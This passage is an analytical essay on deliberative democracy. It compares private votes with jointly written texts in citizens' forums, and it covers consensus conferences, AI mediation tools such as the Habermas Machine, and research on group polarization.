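The choice of experts had a less predictable effect. Nine of the 19 experts in 2003 were economists, yet the panel leaned towards scepticism in its document and wrote that "money isn't everything". The project coordinator told Blok that panel members had lost some respect for the environmental economists, who seemed unable to listen to their concerns. An environmental sociologist had far more success. She proposed a discount rate of zero, which forced the economists to argue publicly about the right rate and revealed how much they disagreed. Parts of her presentation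 reappeared almost word for word in the citizens' document.

The panel may have copied her words because she had the best argument, which is how Habermas hopes discussion will work. It may also have copied them because it was tired, had a deadline, and the sentences were already written. Blok could not find out why, because the panel deliberated in private and nobody kept a record.

Facilitators have influence too, especially on the night of the drafting. The UNU-CRIS manual calls their role during drafting "most sensitive", since they have to encourage the panel without appearing to direct it. It also describes the writing as mentally and emotionally draining. A member who still objects at two in the morning may give in only because 13 other people are waiting to go to bed. Peter Dienel left facilitation and group-building exercises out of the planning cell because he regarded them as "games"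 that made citizens easier to manipulate.

Defenders answer that good facilitation protects a group from distorted judgment. *Consensus Conferences*, an encyclopedia entry on the method, points out that most studies of such distortion in citizen groups looked at groups without a facilitator. A trained facilitator can restrain a domineering member and make sure the panel hears arguments it has missed. The oversight committee also protects the panel. Hendriks adds that organisers have less room to manipulate a consensus conference than a planning cell, because the citizens control more of the agenda.

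Participants can also rebel. In a planning-cell project on sewage sludge in New Jersey in 1988 and 1989, citizens came to distrust the process, rejected the organisers and facilitators, and wrote their own report for the body that had commissioned the project. They could do this because the project was meant to end in recommendations. People who distrust a questionnaire can refuse to answer it but have no obvious way to replace it with a better one.

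Some critics object to the search for agreement itself. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that conflict is an unavoidable part of democratic politics, and that talk of consensus hides it. Two scholars of science policy, Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, ask why agreement should be more useful to policymakers than a clear account of where people disagree. Blok partly shares this view, and values consensus conferences because they make experts disagree in front of citizens, who can then judge for themselves. Blok also thinks agreement may be too much to expect in the most intractable disputes.

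Horst and Irwin partly defend the search for consensus. They trace the Danish ideal of consensus to the nineteenth-century priest and politician N.F.S. Grundtvig, who believed that ordinary people could work out the common good through open discussion. In this tradition, seeking consensus means considering a question from the whole society's point of view, which people can do while arguing fiercely. But the ideal relies on a sense of shared identity, so a country that borrows the conference format may not get the same results.

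Lars Klüver, who directed the Danish Board, has defended the panels more strongly. In *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (1998), he wrote that lay people do as good a job as an ethicist and have "large political credibility" that no single academic could match. Klüver knew the conferences well but had a stake in their reputation. Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, observed that most studies of consensus conferences also came from people closely involved in organising or promoting them.

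Perko (2025) evaluates the strengths and limits of the Danish model using criteria that include transparency, equal opportunity, institutional commitment and how a panel decides that its discussion is over. The last criterion is important for a document written overnight. Members may stop because they agree or because the report is due in the morning, and a reader cannot tell which unless the members also vote on the text in private.

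## The case for combining a shared text with private votes

A group can write its recommendations together and still vote on them by secret ballot. Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which had two randomly selected citizens for every elected politician, voted in secret. As Carson and Schecter explain in *The Role of Voting in Citizens' Juries* (2019), written for newDemocracy, this freed the politicians from censure by their parties and the media.

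### Two separate choices

The usual contrast between confidential surveys and group recommendations conflates two decisions. Organisers have to decide whether the forum will produce a collective result, such as a joint text or an adopted proposal, and whether members will give their final judgment in private or in front of one another.

The arguments for confidential surveys and group recommendations mostly concern different decisions. Fishkin worries about false consensus when others can see members' final judgments, while Cohen's case for mutual justification depends on the group producing a collective result. A forum can respond to both by letting members negotiate a text openly and then vote on it privately.

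| | Members judge in private | Members judge in front of one another |
|---|---|---|
| **The forum adopts a collective result** | Irish Constitutional Convention: secret votes | Danish consensus conference: the panel agrees on a document in the drafting room |
| **The forum adopts no collective result** | Deliberative poll: confidential questionnaires | Public hearing: speakers state their own views and the meeting decides nothing |

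Even with a secret ballot, members know who argued for which sentence during drafting, and someone who depends on the group's goodwill may keep quiet for the whole weekend. But the ballot gives a member who gave way at two in the morning another chance to object, this time in private. Whether that objection changes anything depends on the decision rule.

### How many members have to agree?

Under a unanimity rule, a single member can block a text, so the others have a reason both to listen to the last objector and to pressure that person.

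Carson and Schecter describe a milder version, in which the ideal is a recommendation that all participants can support "or at least live with". In the city considering a charge on drivers, a member who would prefer no charge might tolerate one that gives night workers a discount. The published text would be the same whether that member was enthusiastic or resigned. A private ballot could distinguish enthusiasm from resignation if it offered "support", "can live with" and "cannot accept" as separate answers.

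British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform published *How will the Assembly reach its decisions?* (2003) before its members began work in 2004. The document links consensus to the aim of listening to and respecting all opinions. This describes how members should treat one another, but not how many must agree before a position counts as a consensus. If a consensus-based approach did not work, the assembly's mandate provided for a simple majority vote.

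After almost ten months of study, 50 public hearings and 1,603 written submissions, the assembly took two votes. According to its *Deliberation Phase, Weekend 4* (2004), members voted 142 to 11 against keeping the existing electoral system, then 146 to 7 to propose the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates. If the same 153 people voted both times, at least four of the 11 who wanted to keep the old system also voted to put the new one to the public. The two counts therefore suggest that some members could accept a proposal that was not their first choice.

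A supermajority rule falls between unanimity and a simple majority. newDemocracy usually sets the threshold at 80 percent, discusses it with the client and the participants in advance, and uses it only to break a stalemate. In a jury of 40, a proposal then needs 32 votes. A high threshold gives some protection against sampling error, the risk that a small random group happens to differ from the public. But it also lets nine jurors block a change that 31 support, which usually favours the existing policy.

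newDemocracy treats voting as a last resort because of what it does to discussion. Carson and Schecter argue that people who have picked a side find it harder to accept criticism or change their minds. A bare majority also lets a group stop talking while almost half its members remain unconvinced. Their alternative is for the facilitator to establish what members disagree about, what answers they propose and why, and then ask what new answer everyone could accept. A useful question for an objector is what would have to change in a statement for them to support it. They say that groups which look evenly split can often reach 90 to 100 percent support this way.

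That figure comes from newDemocracy's experience of running juries, and Carson and Schecter acknowledge that little research exists on voting in such forums, including on open versus secret ballots. Their argument also applies mainly to early votes on fixed positions. It is much weaker against a secret vote on a finished text, and they favour secret ballots to protect against peer pressure. Even an early vote may do little harm if nobody else sees it. Participants in the Dallas poll recorded their opinions before the event, and many still changed them.

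When a group does have to vote, Carson and Schecter strongly encourage minority reports. Involve's *Collective decision making* also recommends one where relevant. A minority report adds the dissenters' reasons to the vote count. Suppose 33 of 40 jurors support the charge on drivers and seven vote against it. Four of the seven might oppose any charge, while the other three think this one is too low to reduce traffic. A minister who saw only the vote count might try to satisfy all seven by lowering the charge, which would make those three even less happy.

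However, dissenters have to identify themselves, at least to the group, before they can write a report together. If a juror disagrees but does not want to say so, only a secret ballot will record the disagreement. The ballot and the report therefore work best together, because the ballot shows how many people disagree and the report explains why some of them do.

### Joint reports and private questionnaires in 2008

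An American project from 2008 makes it possible to compare joint reports with their signatories' private views. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, describe six panels, with 74 members in all, that met in different parts of the United States to discuss technologies that might enhance human abilities, such as brain implants. The organisers recruited through advertisements and chose varied panels from the applicants, so this was not a random sample. Of the panellists, 44 percent were Democrats and only 9 percent were Republicans.

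Panellists read a 61-page briefing and filled in a questionnaire. They met locally for a weekend, then joined members of the other panels and outside experts in nine two-hour sessions online. On a second weekend, each of the six panels wrote a report of recommendations that all its members could endorse, and nobody tried to merge the reports. Soon afterwards, the panellists answered a second questionnaire individually online.

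All six panels called for effective regulation and better public information. Five wanted fair access to enhancements, and five wanted research money to go first to treating disease. Only three raised possible military uses. The overlap would be more impressive if the panels had reached their views separately, but they had heard one another's concerns online.

The questionnaires show divisions that a list of recommendations can hide. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, reports that the share of panellists with no opinion on the balance of risks and benefits fell from 55 to 3 percent. Afterwards, 46 percent thought the benefits were greater and 28 percent thought the risks were. After deliberating, 38 percent also said medical insurers should pay for most enhancements, 32 percent said individuals should, and 30 percent were unsure. People in all three groups could endorse a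 call for fair access.

The researchers also asked panellists about their own group's report. Almost 90 percent agreed that it accurately reflected their preferences. On its specific content, 81.2 percent of panellists endorsed almost every major point, 15.9 percent objected to a few, and 2.9 percent objected to many. These percentages are consistent with 69 respondents, divided into 56, 11 and 2.

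About 13 people objected to major points in reports that every member was supposed to be able to endorse. Some may have accepted those points because they liked the report overall, and others may have given in to the group. The questionnaire does not distinguish between these reasons. Hamlett and colleagues take the high level of support as strong evidence that panellists did not sign statements they privately rejected. That seems right for most panellists, but the evidence is too weak to conclude it about all of them. The figures also leave out 12 people who did not complete the final questionnaire. Most of them had dropped out before the last meeting, and they may have been less satisfied than those who stayed.

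Cobb is more cautious about the method as a whole. The project had no randomly assigned comparison group, so it could not show whether working towards a consensus report produced better-informed opinions than a cheaper exercise would have. Cobb found it "not obvious" that consensus conferences were preferable to other ways of informing public opinion.

Another limitation was that panellists gave their private answers after the reports were finished, so their objections could no longer change the text. Organisers could instead hold a private vote on each recommendation while the panel is still meeting, and send back to the panel any that a substantial minority rejects.

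### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind went further and used private rankings to choose the text itself. Their Habermas Machine, presented in 2024, is a system of language models named after the philosopher. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adds details of the voting.

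1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and sends it to the machine.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The machine treats the predictions as votes and keeps the winning draft. It repeats the process until it has four winners.
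5. The members rank these four statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. Each member writes a critique of the selected statement. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. It belongs in the top left cell of the table because members send their opinions and rankings separately and the group ends up with a shared text. Members do not argue face to face, so they learn about one another's reasons mainly through the statements the machine writes.

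Most of the voting is also simulated. The machine drafts 64 statements and discards 60 of them before anyone in the group has read one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences at this stage rather than asking for them. Few people would want to rank 64 statements, but a poor prediction can eliminate a draft that the group would have liked, and nobody would find out. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated election contributed the most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly.

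The original experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). The experiments used a specially trained version of Chinchilla, an early DeepMind language model. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators about 56 percent of the time, and rated its statements higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. Groups were less divided afterwards, and participants preferred the revised statements to the first versions.

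The researchers also measured how much each side influenced the text. They classed members as majority or minority by their initial position on the question, then estimated how closely the winning statement resembled each person's written opinion. In the first round, both sides had influence roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the minority had more than its proportional share. Critiquing a draft seems to help people pull it towards their view.

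This is encouraging, but the measure is coarse. It counts someone who supports a lower voting age for an unusual reason as part of the majority, even if the statement omits that reason. Chooi and colleagues add that the result holds only on average across the experiments and is not guaranteed for the minority in any particular group.

### Which statement deserves to win?

Chooi and colleagues blame the voting rule for this lack of a guarantee. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. If a majority prefers one statement to each of the others, that statement wins, however strongly the minority dislikes it.

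| Rank | Six members | Four members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: charge every driver | D: no charge |
| 2 | B: charge, with a discount for night workers | C: charge at rush hour only |
| 3 | C: charge at rush hour only | B: charge, with a discount for night workers |
| 4 | D: no charge | A: charge every driver |

Statement A beats each of the others by six votes to four, so the Schulze method selects it. Yet four people in ten consider it the worst option, so it would be odd to call it the group's common ground.

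Chooi and colleagues propose a test from voting theory called the proportional veto core. A coalition that makes up a fraction *t* of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than a fraction 1 − *t* of the options to it. The four members are 40 percent of the group, so they need more than 60 percent. They all prefer B, C and D to A, which is 75 percent of the options, so they can block A. The six need more than 40 percent, which lets them block C and D. Only B survives, because the six prefer just one option to it (25 percent) and the four prefer two (50 percent).

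No one ranked the discount for night workers first or last. Whether it should win is partly a question of values. Someone who believes in majority rule could reasonably object that six people have lost their preferred policy. The veto rule is better suited to a forum that wants to claim common ground than to one that has to choose between two incompatible policies.

It also gives power to whoever supplies the options. If the machine had produced several near-copies of D, the shares in the calculation would have changed. Chooi and colleagues therefore say that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They tested their approach on preferences simulated by ChatGPT, and the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that scored poorly on their measure of common ground. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly scored well, but much less so when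 the researchers had not fitted them to the population. How real groups would judge the results is still unknown.

Other critics doubt that a machine should aim for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's 2025 objection, which draws on Habermas's own theory. On Volpe's reading, Habermas sees consensus as a precondition for good discussion and does not say that discussion should be steered towards it. A system that searches for the most widely endorsed wording may therefore leave out the process Habermas valued, in which people work out their positions with one another.

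Palomo Hernández, also writing in 2025, argues that technical choices already contain a view of what deliberation is for. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine is an example, because its designers experimented with different ways of combining predicted ratings. Suppose four people would give a statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth would give it 1, while all five would give another statement 5. Adding up the scores selects the first statement, by 29 points to 25, but counting only the least satisfied person's score selects the second. More computing power can't settle which rule is right, so a forum would have to choose one before its members start writing.

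### Several statements instead of one

If people disagree deeply, a single statement may have to be vague to win their support. Some software is therefore designed to describe the disagreement instead. On Polis, the platform that Anthropic used in its Collective Constitutional AI experiment, people vote on one another's statements, and the software groups participants who vote alike. But Polis can only show statements that someone thought to submit.

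In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write statements and a voting procedure to decide which to publish. Suppose 100 people have described their opinions and the organisers want five statements, each representing 20 people. The model looks for a statement that some group of 20 would all rate highly, with the lowest of their ratings as high as possible. The organisers add it to the list and set those 20 people aside. The model then searches again among the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

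If the model answered perfectly, the result would satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. If 20 people would all call a certain statement "excellent", at least one of them must get a statement that they consider at least excellent. This guarantees little to any one person, but it stops the process from ignoring a whole group of that size. It guarantees nothing to a group of 15 with an unusual opinion. They would need a longer list, such as one with ten statements, which would lower the threshold to ten people.

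"Balanced" means that each statement represents the same number of people. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up with a similar title, shows why this matters. If 80 people hold one view and 20 hold the opposite, a list with one statement for each side represents everybody but makes the two views look equally popular. A balanced list of five would give four statements to the larger group and one to the smaller.

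Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy, where a single consensus statement would probably have had little content. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views in their own words and to rate five example statements on a seven-level scale. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then predicted how people would rate statements it had not seen them rate. Its predictions were off by 0.93 levels on average, and it put pairs of ratings in the right order about 87 percent of the time.

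The process then produced five statements, and a new sample of 100 people rated them. The researchers divided these people into equal groups and matched each group to a statement. Of the 100 participants, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two levels, and only one chose a level below "well". This is a strong result, especially because the participants' own opinions had not gone into the statements. But the researchers made the matches after seeing the ratings, so the figure measures how well the statements fit people under the best available matching. It does not show that people would be happy with the whole list.

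The pilot was a survey without any deliberation, although organisers could run the same process at the end of a forum. The output would most resemble that of a deliberative poll, since participants answer separately and adopt no common position. It would also address one complaint about polls, because each statement can include reasons and conditions that a percentage leaves out. But the process cannot produce a decision, so an AI company that received five incompatible statements on how its model should discuss abortion would still have to choose one or write a compromise itself.

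### What machine-written texts can lose

In all these systems, a language model puts people's opinions into words. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, warn that model-written summaries often under-represent minority viewpoints, citing Zhu and colleagues (2025) among other studies. Minority views are also often under-represented in models' training text, so a model may treat an unusual opinion as noise or rewrite it to resemble a more familiar one.

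This seems to contradict the finding that minorities had at least proportional influence in the Habermas Machine. But that system had special training, held votes on its drafts and invited critiques. An organiser who pastes 200 comments into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a summary has none of these safeguards, so it would be a mistake to extend the favourable result to machine summaries in general.

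Votes alone may not reveal an omission either, since someone who ranks four statements can pick the least bad without noticing that all four leave out the same argument. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* concludes that endorsement is not a sufficient measure of quality, and that participants should also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. People can contest the Habermas Machine's drafts by critiquing them, but tracing how it represents them is harder. Tessler and colleagues concede that language models are opaque and unpredictable, which can undermine the legitimacy of the text the models write. They recommend continuous checks on whether the mediator is treating people fairly.

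High endorsement can also mean that a text has avoided the difficult choices. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulated discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents. In each discussion, AI agents drafted a policy, with each agent representing one simulated person. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. When the researchers then made the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, differences appeared. Human groups may agree less readily than simulated ones, but the American panels of 2008 had a similar problem when they endorsed fair access to enhancements while disagreeing about who should pay.

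Anthis and colleagues studied a more radical way to save people's time, in which an agent interviews a person and then deliberates on that person's behalf. The idea responds to a limit that *Habermolt* (2026) identifies in earlier systems, which can combine thousands of opinions quickly but still require participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

However, delegation creates new inequalities, and may favour people who write better instructions for their agents. In almost 6,000 further simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the final budget if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Their influence also depended on the underlying AI model.

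The researchers also had 746 people try three methods of setting an AI safety budget. Participants preferred having an AI agent represent them over giving their opinions to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most liked joining the discussion themselves best, although all the other speakers were AI agents.

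## Does aiming at agreement distort people's judgment?

A secret ballot can reveal disagreement that people have kept to themselves. But if working towards agreement changes what they think, and not only what they are willing to say, a secret ballot at the end will record views that have already changed.

Fishkin expects a consensus task to do this kind of damage, and defenders of joint texts expect a good facilitator to prevent it. Researchers have tested parts of both claims. They have data on thousands of cases in which groups discussed an issue without having to agree, but only on a few small groups that sought agreement in poor conditions. An experiment that comes close to comparing the two endings directly had 135 participants.

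### Why a group might drift to one side

Most of the worry goes back to Cass Sunstein's argument that discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) gives the example of people who tend to support gun control before they meet and will probably support it more enthusiastically afterwards.

*On a danger of deliberative democracy* (Sunstein, 2002) gives three explanations for why people's views can become more extreme when they deliberate in a group. First, if nine of a group's twelve members lean towards charging drivers to enter the city centre, most of the arguments they hear will favour the charge, so even someone who listens fairly hears a lopsided case. Second, people care how they compare with others. A member who thinks of herself as greener than average may discover that everyone at the table is just as green, and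 move further to stay ahead of them. Third, many people hold moderate views because they are unsure, and when they learn that others agree with them, they become more confident and more extreme.

A secret ballot does not protect against a one-sided set of arguments. Sunstein points out that people who treat one another as equals and sincerely want to find the truth can still polarize, because they can only weigh the arguments that someone brings up.

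Social pressure can strongly affect people's answers even when no one offers an argument. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working without pressure got it wrong less than 1 percent of the time. When everyone else in the room, all working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, the error rate rose to 36.8 percent. However, a forum rarely leaves one person alone against a unanimous group, and its members can ask each other for reasons.

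Juries are a closer parallel, because they have to agree. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people eligible for jury service for *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000). Jurors first decided on their own how much a company should pay in punitive damages, then agreed on a verdict. The verdicts were systematically higher than the amount the median juror had chosen alone. Sunstein reports that in 27 percent of cases the jury awarded at least as much as its most severe member had wanted beforehand.

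The researchers think it is easier to win an argument for a higher award than for a lower one. If so, a group can shift because one side has a rhetorical advantage, whatever most members thought at the start. For ratings of how severe the punishment should be, the researchers found something closer to ordinary polarization, in which discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

But all of these juries had to reach a verdict, so the results can't show whether having to agree caused the shift, or whether jurors would have moved just as far after discussing the case and writing down separate amounts.

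An opinion can become more extreme without becoming worse. Sunstein himself says that polarization probably helped the movement against slavery. Calling a shift a distortion requires some idea of what people would think if they had considered the question properly.

### Measuring the shift

Luskin and colleagues designed their study around this problem. Fishkin is a co-author, so the team has a stake in how deliberative polls perform, but they define their measures precisely enough for others to use. They place each person's opinion of a policy on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measure three changes in each discussion group.

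- **Homogenization** is a fall in the spread of opinions. Its formula is *H* = *s*₁ − *s*₂, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations before and after discussion. A standard deviation measures how far members typically are from the group's average.
- **Polarization** is a move of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale. With *m*₁ and *m*₂ as the averages before and after, *P* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × *S*. *S* is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below.
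- **Domination** is a move of the group's average towards the starting position of its socially advantaged members, such as men or people with more education or income. Here *D* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × *R*, where *R* is 1 if the advantaged members' average began above the group's and −1 if it began below.

A negative result means the opposite change, so a negative *P*, for example, means that the group became more moderate or crossed to the other side.

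Suppose four residents discuss the charge on drivers, with 0 for strong opposition and 1 for strong support. Clara and David are university graduates.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clara | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| David | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| **Standard deviation** | 0.245 | 0.1 |

Homogenization is 0.245 − 0.1 = 0.145. The average started above 0.5 and rose by 0.1, so polarization is 0.1. The graduates' average of 0.8 was above the group's, so domination is also 0.1. If Anna and Ben had been the graduates instead, their average of 0.4 would have been below the group's, so domination for the same discussion would have been −0.1.

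Only Anna changed her position. Perhaps the others pressured her until she gave in, or perhaps she had worried about the cost of her mother's hospital visits and then learned that patients would be exempt. The formulas give the same numbers in both cases.

Luskin and colleagues call these two processes social dynamics and weighing the merits. Social dynamics include the wish for approval, the habit of avoiding disagreement, and the tendency of groups to pay less attention to hesitant speakers. Weighing the merits means considering the arguments and evidence with an open mind, which should move people towards their "full-consideration" attitudes, the opinions they would hold with unlimited information and time to think. A change is a distortion if it takes people further from those attitudes.

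Nobody can observe the attitude a person would hold after full consideration, so the researchers look for patterns across many groups. Social dynamics should push most groups the same way. People who want approval move closer together and towards the side that is already ahead, and if less educated members speak less or are listened to less, the group moves towards the views of the better educated. The scores for these three shifts should then be well above zero on average, and positive in far more than half of all cases.

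The effect of weighing the merits depends on what was wrong with people's opinions to begin with, so it has no built-in direction of this kind. If one-sided news has driven people towards the extremes, good information would bring them back. On a subject few people have thought about, many sit near the middle out of ignorance, and good information might move them outwards. Luskin and colleagues expect these situations to be about equally common, so each of the three changes should occur in roughly half of all cases. Because politics has become more tribal, they allow for slightly more homogenization and slightly less of the other two.

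High scores are therefore a useful warning sign, but low scores are harder to interpret. Pressure to conform could narrow opinions while new information spreads them out, leaving the score near zero. A low score shows that pressure did not outweigh other influences, but it may still have affected some members.

### Twenty-one deliberative polls

Luskin and colleagues applied the measures to 21 deliberative polls held between 1994 and 2009. Eleven took place in the United States, five in Britain, and the rest in Australia, Bulgaria, China and the European Union as a whole. The 5,736 participants deliberated in 372 small groups on 139 policy issues. Each group discussed several issues, for a total of 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue.

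| Change | Average score | Share of cases in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by members with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

Opinions became more alike in about six cases out of ten, but only slightly. Average homogenization in these polls was below 0.015, the amount that would result if two people at the ends of a group of 20, with opinions spread across most of the scale, each moved inwards by a tenth of the scale. Groups became more moderate slightly more often than they polarized.

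The average score for domination by men is positive but tiny, even though groups moved towards the men's position in fewer than half of the cases. Groups must therefore have moved further, on average, when they moved that way than in the other cases.

Participants did change their opinions, despite these low scores. The average person moved by about 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale, and the average group by about 0.09. But the groups moved in different directions, so their movements largely cancelled out.

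Advantaged and disadvantaged participants also influenced each other. Less educated members moved by 0.023 towards the starting position of the better educated, who moved by 0.057 towards theirs. A study by Alice Siu, cited by Luskin and colleagues, found that the two groups spoke for about equally long. This partly answers Sunstein's warning that people of low status often stay quiet in mixed groups.

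Some of the moderation may be a statistical effect. People answer questionnaires a little carelessly, so a group may seem to lean one way partly by chance. Its second set of answers will then tend to fall closer to the middle even if nobody has changed their mind. The same random error makes subgroups look further apart at first than they really are, and closer together later. But these errors are probably small and could hardly hide the strong, regular polarization that Sunstein's argument would predict.

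Sunstein noticed in 1999 that Fishkin's groups did not polarize systematically. In the British poll on crime, the share of participants who thought imprisoning more offenders was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 percent. Sunstein gave most of the credit to the balanced briefing, which supplied arguments that participants might not have raised themselves. But on other questions, discussion enlarged the majority. In an American poll, for example, support for more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support rose from 70 to 85 percent. Sunstein thought much of Fishkin's data supported the polarization hypothesis. The later and much larger count, in which only 45 percent of cases polarized, suggests that he was generalising from too few questions.

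None of the 21 polls asked participants to agree on anything, which is the main limitation of this evidence for choosing between surveys and joint texts. The results show that people can discuss politics for a weekend without becoming uniform or extreme, but they don't show what would have happened if the same people had spent the last day writing a statement.

Luskin and colleagues expect a consensus task to distort judgment more. When organisers ask for agreement, participants know that their opinions are expected to converge. Members who see a majority forming may go along with it so that the group can finish. The researchers also suspect that pressure to agree leaves less room to weigh the merits, which would make polarization and domination more likely.

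They suggest that two other features of deliberative polls help. Moderators discourage people from announcing their conclusions, so the group has no running tally of opinions to follow, and random assignment brings a wider range of arguments to each table. A citizens' assembly could adopt both features for most of its programme.

Luskin and colleagues admit there is little systematic evidence on the effects of individual design features. They leave open how much of the difference between deliberative polls and other forums comes from the task and how much from better sampling.

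They also distinguish agreeing on an action from holding the same opinion. People who compromise on a charge with a discount for night workers may still disagree about whether drivers should pay at all. In the American technology panels of 2008, for example, some panellists privately objected to major points in reports that their groups had endorsed, so working on a joint text had evidently not made everyone think alike.

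### Like-minded groups in Colorado

An experiment in Colorado did ask people to seek consensus, and the results look much worse. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with people from their own city. They rated their opinions privately before and after each discussion.

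Discussion mainly made group members more extreme. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative, so the two cities ended the experiment further apart than they started. Opinions within the groups also became more alike, even in the private ratings.

The fall in private disagreement shows the limits of confidentiality. Participants' answers converged even though they had no need to please anyone when they filled in the final form. A secret ballot at the end would have accurately recorded the narrower range of opinion, but it would not have restored the original range.

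The search for consensus may not have caused these changes, because the experiment differed from a normal deliberative forum in at least four ways.

The groups were like-minded, so their members heard mostly arguments for one side. The researchers did not give them a balanced briefing, which might have supplied the missing arguments. Each discussion lasted about 15 minutes, which let members learn each other's views but left little time to examine them. The groups were also supposed to reach a consensus. All four features were present in every group, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

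The consensus task explains the narrower spread more naturally than it explains the shift to the extremes. If a group's members begin at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, they could agree by meeting at 0.7, which would reduce the spread to zero without moving the average. If they all ended up at 0.85, there would have to be another explanation, such as a lopsided set of arguments or growing confidence.

### What happens when like-minded people get a briefing

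Finnish researchers later tested like-minded groups under much better conditions. For *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (2013), Grönlund, Herne and Setälä sent a questionnaire on immigration to 12,000 adults in and around Turku. They combined 14 questions into a scale from 0 to 14, with higher scores for more favourable attitudes, and left out people near the middle. In the spring of 2012, 207 people with clear views for or against immigration came for a day of discussion.

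The researchers randomly assigned some people to groups that shared their general view and others to mixed groups with four people from each side. Everyone received a short factual briefing. Trained moderators read out rules about respecting others and giving reasons, and the groups talked for about four hours, with a lunch break. They did not have to reach a decision. Each person filled in a questionnaire at the end.

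Like-minded company was not enough to polarize opponents of immigration. Those who talked to one another became more favourable to it, by 0.67 points on average. Opponents in mixed groups moved much further, from 4.33 to 6.12. Supporters did not change significantly in mixed groups. In like-minded groups they did polarize, becoming slightly more favourable, but the change was only just statistically significant.

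In Turku, both sides learned roughly as much in like-minded groups as in mixed ones. Members of like-minded groups did not reinforce one another's factual mistakes, which Sunstein had warned may happen when people hear only their own side. Grönlund and Herne add in *Experimental Methods* that the supporters who polarized most in like-minded groups were those who had learned nothing during the day.

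Three problems limit what we can conclude from the opponents' change of heart. People with the most hostile views were less likely to turn up. People chosen for their extreme scores also tend to score closer to the middle the next time, partly because careless answers are rarely repeated. Some participants may also have found it awkward to express hostility to immigrants at a university event, even on a questionnaire. These problems affect the size of the change more than the comparison between mixed and like-minded groups, because the researchers assigned people to the groups by lottery.

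Like the conservative groups in Colorado, the opponents in Turku talked mostly to people who shared their general view. Unlike the Colorado groups, they had hours to talk, a briefing, a moderator and no need to agree. Talking with like-minded people therefore doesn't always make someone more extreme, but any of these differences, or the difference in country and topic, could explain why it did so in Colorado and not in Turku.

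### A secret ballot or a common statement

To find out how a group's task affects people's judgment, researchers have to vary the task and keep everything else the same. Setälä, Grönlund and Herne (2010) came close to this in *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power*. In November 2006, 135 people in the Turku region discussed whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant.

For the experiment in *Deliberation and Civic Virtue*, Grönlund, Setälä and Herne (2008) invited a random sample of 2,500 voters and chose participants from the 244 who were willing to come. The participants took a knowledge quiz, read a briefing and questioned four experts, two for nuclear power and two against. They then split into 12 groups of 10 to 13 people and talked for three hours with a moderator. Six groups ended with a secret ballot, in which members could vote yes, vote no or hand in a blank ballot.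 The other six wrote a common statement. A lottery decided which group each participant joined. After the ballot or statement, all participants answered the same individual questionnaire.

Setälä and colleagues expected the common statement to encourage people to explain themselves more thoroughly, but saw a risk of group pressure. They found no systematic difference in how opinions changed or in their indicators of social pressure. Participants who wrote statements learned more.

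The briefing answered six of the ten quiz questions on energy. People in the statement groups improved more on the other four. Everyone had heard the same experts, so the extra learning probably came from the group sessions. This may be because people who have to write down what they agree on need to check which facts are right, while people who are about to vote can leave a factual dispute unresolved.

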